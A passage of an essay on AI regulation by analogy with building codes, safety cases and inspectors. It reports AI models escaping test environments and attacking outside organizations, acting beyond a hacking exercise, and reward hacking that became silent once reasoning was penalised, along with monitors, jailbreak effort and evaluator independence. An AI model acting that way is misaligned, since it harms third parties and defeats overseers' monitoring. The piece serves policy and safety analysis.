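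The law exempts research, and some lawyers think the exemption covers both incidents. But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that the Commission may open formal investigations in December or January. On 6 December, the Commission was still studying the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

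More than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the European Commission had only requested more information. The American CDC took less than a month to suspend its recommendation of the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield once it had 15 reports of blocked bowels. The comparison is a little unfair because the Commission gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August and may lose in court if it acts on a weak legal theory. But the CDC could suspend its recommendation while researchers were still measuring the risk, and AI companies can release several new models during an investigation.

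Investigating companies that disclose their own failures also gives others a reason to keep quiet. A regulator can reduce this problem by punishing concealment much more heavily than the failure itself, provided it can discover what companies conceal. In the Hugging Face case, this was possible because the victim noticed the failure.

### The first failure

If analysts need k reports to recognize a problem, and people report a fraction r of cases, about k/r cases will occur before anyone acts. For a drug reaction that takes three reports to notice, with 6 per cent of cases reported, that is 50 patients. Complete logs and strict reporting duties could raise r to 1, and a regulator could decide to act on a single case, but that case would still have to happen first. Society can tolerate this when the first case is one patient's liver failure, but not when it is an attack that kills a million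 people.

Near misses can help if milder incidents come before the catastrophe. If 1 escape in 100 does grave damage, and each escape is independent of the others, an average of 99 less harmful escapes will come before the first grave one, though there is still a 1 in 100 chance that the first escape is grave. The Hugging Face breach had limited consequences, but Booth notes that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. Near misses are useful only if someone notices them and acts, which OpenAI failed to do in the weeks before the breach.

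Some catastrophes may happen without visible warning signs. Someone who tries and fails to develop a biological weapon with a model's help won't report the failure. If they ran an open-weight model on their own computer, no developer has a log of the attempt either, so the first sign anyone else sees could be an outbreak.

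## Design codes for general-purpose AI

Nobody can learn from a reporting system until something has gone wrong. A building code applies at the design stage, so it looks like a better model for harms that must not happen even once. A committee writing a code for AI would need a measured load, a measured strength and a margin between them. It would also need a record of accepted practice, because structural engineers set their safety targets by calculating how safe existing buildings were.

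### Loads that search for weak points

The load on a floor is the weight it carries, but the load on an AI model depends on the danger being guarded against. For theft of the model's weights, the load is the skill and money of the thieves. In 2024 RAND, an American think tank, proposed a scale for this that runs from amateurs to the best-funded operations of the most capable states. For misuse, the load is the effort people put into getting round the model's safeguards. For harmful action by the model itself, the load is whatever the model can do, and the strength to withstand it comes largely from the controls around the model.

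Testers can quantify some of this. Suppose experts need 40 hours on average to get past a model's safeguards, with a standard deviation of 8 hours, and attackers give up after 10 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 6. The difference between the two times has a mean of 30 hours and a standard deviation of 10, so the reliability index is 3 and about 1 attacker in 740 succeeds. Ellingwood's group chose the same index for floors. But if 1,000 people attack independently, there is a 74 per cent chance that at least one gets through, and that person can publish the method. Unlike snow on a roof, attackers look for weak points, and one success can make the next easier.

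Measuring what a model can do is getting harder. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, often measures a task's difficulty by how long a person would need to do it. Its June progress report (METR, 2026) describes a benchmark in which AI agents re-create complex programs without seeing the source code, and notes that they can finish tasks that would take people weeks. Such a test is informative only while models still fail parts of it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish one model from a better one. Saturated tests give only a lower bound on a model's ability, as if an engineer knew only that a load exceeded some value.

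### What companies have to do now

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the closest thing to a building code for AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted its deadlines for reporting incidents. Its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, covers the most capable models. A company that signs must write a safety framework, test for four named dangers, decide whether the risks are acceptable, and send the AI Office a report on each model. The four dangers are help with biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

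The code requires companies to leave a safety margin for abilities that improve after testing, tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, and safeguards that work less well than expected. But each company chooses its own limit and the size of its margin, whereas boilermakers in 1915 had a set factor of safety of 5.

European standards bodies are writing rules closer to conventional technical standards. In 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards on subjects such as risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity. Once the Commission lists such a "harmonised" standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following it meets the matching part of the AI Act. The standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline, and the EU has since postponed the duties that these standards support to December 2027 and August 2028. The standards cover high-risk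 uses, such as software that screens job applicants, rather than general-purpose models. The Code of Practice serves for those models until harmonised standards exist. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, covered quality management, or how a company organizes its work.

The large developers also have their own safety frameworks. Google describes its framework as a set of protocols built around "Critical Capability Levels", the levels of ability at which a model could do severe harm without stronger protection. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows the procedure. For each danger, staff describe how the harm could happen, test the model against the threshold, have outsiders test it too, and draw a conclusion. This is a sensible way to decide when a model needs more protection, but it doesn't specify how to build the model. A company can also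 change its own thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists two that were revised since the previous report, one for AI that automates AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons.

Anthropic's report is also close to what engineers call a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people. Anthropic published a trial version for AI in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was very low but not fully negligible.

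The August report bases its argument about misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer didn't intend) on eight main claims. Three of these are that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm. Separating the claims lets a critic attack a particular step. But if a conclusion needs eight independent claims, each 95 per cent likely to be true, there is only a 66 per cent chance that all eight are true. Anthropic's claims partly support one another, so its argument should be stronger than that. Nobody can calculate how much stronger, because the report expresses likelihoods in phrases such as "somewhat unlikely".

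A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its recent safety case had missed the design flaws behind the fire. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. One of Anthropic's supporting claims likewise relies on experience with its earlier models. That experience is reasonable evidence alongside the report's three other arguments, but it would be poor evidence alone.

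So European officials and the companies themselves mostly regulate process and documents, whereas a building inspector checks the paperwork and also measures the steel on site.

### Parts around the model

A committee could write design rules today for the equipment around a model, because engineers understand encryption, firewalls and access logs far better than they understand the model itself. The Code of Practice already includes some such rules. Companies that follow its security appendix list every device that holds a model's weights and encrypt stored weights to a stated strength, or use other measures that achieve the same objectives. Building codes similarly allow unlisted materials that perform as well as listed ones.

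The table gives examples of what a fuller code might contain.

| Part | Possible rule | How an inspector could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Only named staff can copy a model's weights | Compare the list of names with the access logs |
| Isolation | Test environments block every outside connection that nobody has approved | Try to reach the internet from inside before each test |
| Logging | Agents' actions go to a record that the agents can't alter | Plant known events and see whether they appear |
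| Shutdown | An operator can stop every running copy within a set time | Hold an unannounced drill |
| Weight security | No single employee can export the weights | Hire professionals to attempt a theft |

The incidents of 2026 support some of these rules. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organizations, then found a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that all four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The testers told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Trying to load a web page from inside the environment would have revealed the connection.

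Anthropic then struggled to work out which tests had had internet access. Its staff first searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set from tests with access, including the transcript of the fourth break-in. They widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. They found no further cases as serious. If a rule had required testers to record each environment's network access, the search would presumably have been much shorter.

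The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, stopped giving them open internet access as standard after one of its own hacking exercises went wrong. It had deliberately connected Anthropic's Mythos 5 to the internet, which was then its standard procedure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organizations. The institute's change didn't require a theory of why Mythos 5 had gone too far. Similarly, bridge engineers began using wind tunnels before they agreed on why the Tacoma Narrows bridge had fallen.

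Isolation rules like these protect outsiders during a test, but companies sell agents that are useful because they can act on the internet. A barrier that holds one model also may not hold the next. OpenAI's models broke out when they attacked Hugging Face; they had not been connected by mistake. A code would therefore have to rate each kind of barrier for models up to some level of hacking ability, as inspectors rate a boiler for a maximum pressure, and somebody would have to keep measuring that ability. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security, but also to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, which a firewall can't correct.

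### A rule learned from a training accident

Developers can also learn rules about training from their failures. Google described one such failure in October 2026, in the safety report on Gemini 4 Argon that accompanied *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. A common problem is reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a good grade without doing the task, for example by altering a program's tests so that faulty code passes. In a small training run unconnected with any product, Google had accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the written reasoning.

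*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report's results. During training, terms associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning. Yet signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of hacks that were silent, meaning the model didn't mention them, rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the signs in the solutions track the true number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 of them silent, there would be 126 by the end, about 46 of them silent. Silent hacking would have roughly quadrupled, while anyone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have concluded that hacking was becoming less common.

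A simple calculation suggests why this happens. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 30 per cent of the time and earns 1 point when it does, a shortcut always earns 1 point, and mentioning the shortcut loses half a point. Honest work then earns 0.3 on average, an open shortcut 0.5 and a silent one 1. Raising the penalty to 0.9 cuts the open shortcut's score to 0.1, below honest work, but the silent shortcut still earns 1. Training strengthens whatever scores best, and since about one hack in nine was silent at the start, it had silent hacks to strengthen.

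A code clause based on this accident might read:

> During training, no reward or penalty may depend on a model's written reasoning. The software that grades the model must receive only its actions and final answers. The developer must confirm this before each run and keep a record. If the grader has received any reasoning, the developer must measure how often the model takes shortcuts without mentioning them. The developer may not treat the model's reasoning as a safeguard until that rate returns to its earlier level. A developer may use another method after showing that it does not raise the rate.

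The second and third sentences matter because companies break the rule by accident. A developer can agree with the principle and still connect the wrong text to the grader. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August document, lists among the company's disclosures that it had exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

Before a committee made the clause general, researchers would need more evidence than one accident can provide. Google compared the run with a similar one in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and in that run the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The comparison is good, but it has only one run in each group. AI researchers can get much better evidence than structural engineers can, because they can start any number of runs from identical copies of a model. If they trained ten pairs, with the penalty in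 one run of each pair, and silent hacking was higher with the penalty in all ten pairs, chance alone would produce that result about once in 1,000 times.

Researchers would also have to test models of different sizes and from different companies, and vary the strength of the penalty. Earlier experiments with other models suggest that light pressure on reasoning can reduce cheating and that heavier pressure teaches models to hide it, so a total ban on such pressure may be stricter than necessary. Grading only the final answer might also change the reasoning indirectly, since the same model writes both. To detect hacks the model doesn't mention, researchers need a way of counting hacks that doesn't depend on what the model writes.

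The clause also assumes that written reasoning is worth protecting. Even with no penalty, Google's model did not mention 11.2 per cent of its hacks. Cheng points out that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because no test for it existed. Reading that model's reasoning may therefore tell a developer less than reading another's. If developers move to models that do most of their reasoning without words, the clause will protect little.

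I would still expect a committee to adopt it provisionally.

The clause places little burden on a developer, and breaking it can disable one of the few ways of seeing what a model is doing. The 1914 boiler code banned lap seams for similar reasons, before anyone understood metal fatigue well.

### A margin that shrinks

Isolation and training rules matter less when models are too weak to do serious damage, and much of today's safety comes from that weakness. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and much less on safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling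 out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

Approving a model because it lacks the ability to do a dangerous task is like approving a boiler because the fire under it is too small to burst it. The reasoning is sound only until the model's abilities grow, and AI developers build more capable models every few months. If a dangerous task takes twice the ability that the best model has, the factor of safety is 2. If ability on that measure then doubles in a year, the margin disappears, even though nobody has weakened a safeguard. By contrast, a steel beam loses strength slowly, if at all, and its designer knows the load that the code allows.

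The published assessments already show some narrowing. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low" in its previous report and "low" in August. METR's ratings of the related risk of AI automating research rose similarly. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low because other evidence indicated that the model couldn't automate research, but it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The company had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still rated the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models as low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

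The record that a code committee would need for calibration is mostly private. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot inspection in early 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, of the agents they use internally. If the inspection were repeated every year, the results could become a shared record. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because it might help competitors. The evaluators could publish their conclusions about risk, but other engineers would need the underlying evidence to recalculate a margin.

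### Slow codes and fast models

American model building codes are updated every three years, and engineers took six years to replace the welded joint design that failed in the Northridge earthquake. If a developer releases a new AI model every four months, a three-year cycle spans nine models. A code that depends on details of how today's models work could be out of date before the committee votes on it.

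A requirement to encrypt weights or test a firewall from inside may stay useful for many generations of models, but a threshold tied to a particular benchmark may be outdated after one. METR has concluded that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is more promising than assessing each model at release. The same approach would suit a design code, because an inspector who checks how a company isolates its tests doesn't have to start again with every new model.

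A code can also spread mistakes. A flaw in a popular model reaches every copy at once, and if a code required all developers to train their models in the same way, a flaw in that method could reach every company's models. Developers can repair the models they host much faster than anyone can repair a city's steel frames, but they can't repair copies that others have downloaded. A committee could reduce the danger of a shared mistake by allowing alternatives, as the last sentence of the draft clause does, though this would give inspectors more work.

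Codes can adapt more quickly to new technology if they rely on performance requirements and if regulators issue provisional rules for designs that the existing ones don't cover, as aviation regulators do. In 2007 the Federal Aviation Administration wrote special conditions for the large lithium-ion batteries on Boeing's new 787, because its general rules predated them. Boeing estimated that a battery would vent smoke or fluid less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013 two batteries failed within ten days, when the fleet had flown about 52,000 hours. Boeing's estimate implied at most about 0.005 failures by then.

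The provisional rule had failed to prevent a bad estimate, but nobody died, and the agency grounded the aircraft until April. Boeing redesigned the battery and enclosed it in a steel box that vents smoke outside the aircraft, although investigators hadn't established what started the failures. The box helps whatever the cause, which is the best argument for writing codes for the parts around an AI model first. Provisional rules rely on conditions like the ones in this case, where the fire was visible, the regulator could ground every 787 in the country, and the first failures were survivable.

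Another weakness of performance requirements for AI is that regulators can specify a result only as precisely as someone can measure it. The wall at Grenfell Tower had to resist the spread of fire "adequately", and manufacturers exploited the tests of fire resistance. A requirement that a model be adequately honest would be even easier to exploit, especially if the model can detect when it is being tested.

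### Engineers who sign

AI has no equivalent of the licensed engineer who signs a building's drawings, and software engineering has mostly operated without one too. Only 81 people took the American licensing exam in software engineering between 2013 and 2019, and the examiners then dropped it. Around 2000, the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society of computer scientists, had opposed licensing software engineers as premature.

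That objection applies even more strongly to AI models. A court decides whether an engineer was negligent by asking what a competent colleague would have done, so a licence means little without an accepted body of practice. No engineer could honestly certify that a large language model will behave safely in untested cases, but one could certify that the test environment was isolated, the logs are complete, and the grader never saw the model's reasoning. Personal liability for those statements would also give the engineer a reason to refuse if a manager wanted to skip a check before a launch.

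Somebody independent still has to inspect the work. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, along with company hardware and desks. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the company cannot veto publication of their risk analyses. This is an improvement on the October review, which Jurkovic and colleagues wrote from the risk report alone. Anthropic could have blocked that review, though it made no redactions.

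Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued a month earlier that such an arrangement would not be enough. Gyges says METR has too few staff, some of whom have close social ties to employees of AI companies and share a building with them. Such ties would often disqualify an accountant from auditing a client. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Gyges replies that a bank can't remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Evaluators with that little power can still discover a disconnected log or a leaking test environment and tell the public, but they can't order work to stop, as a building inspector can.
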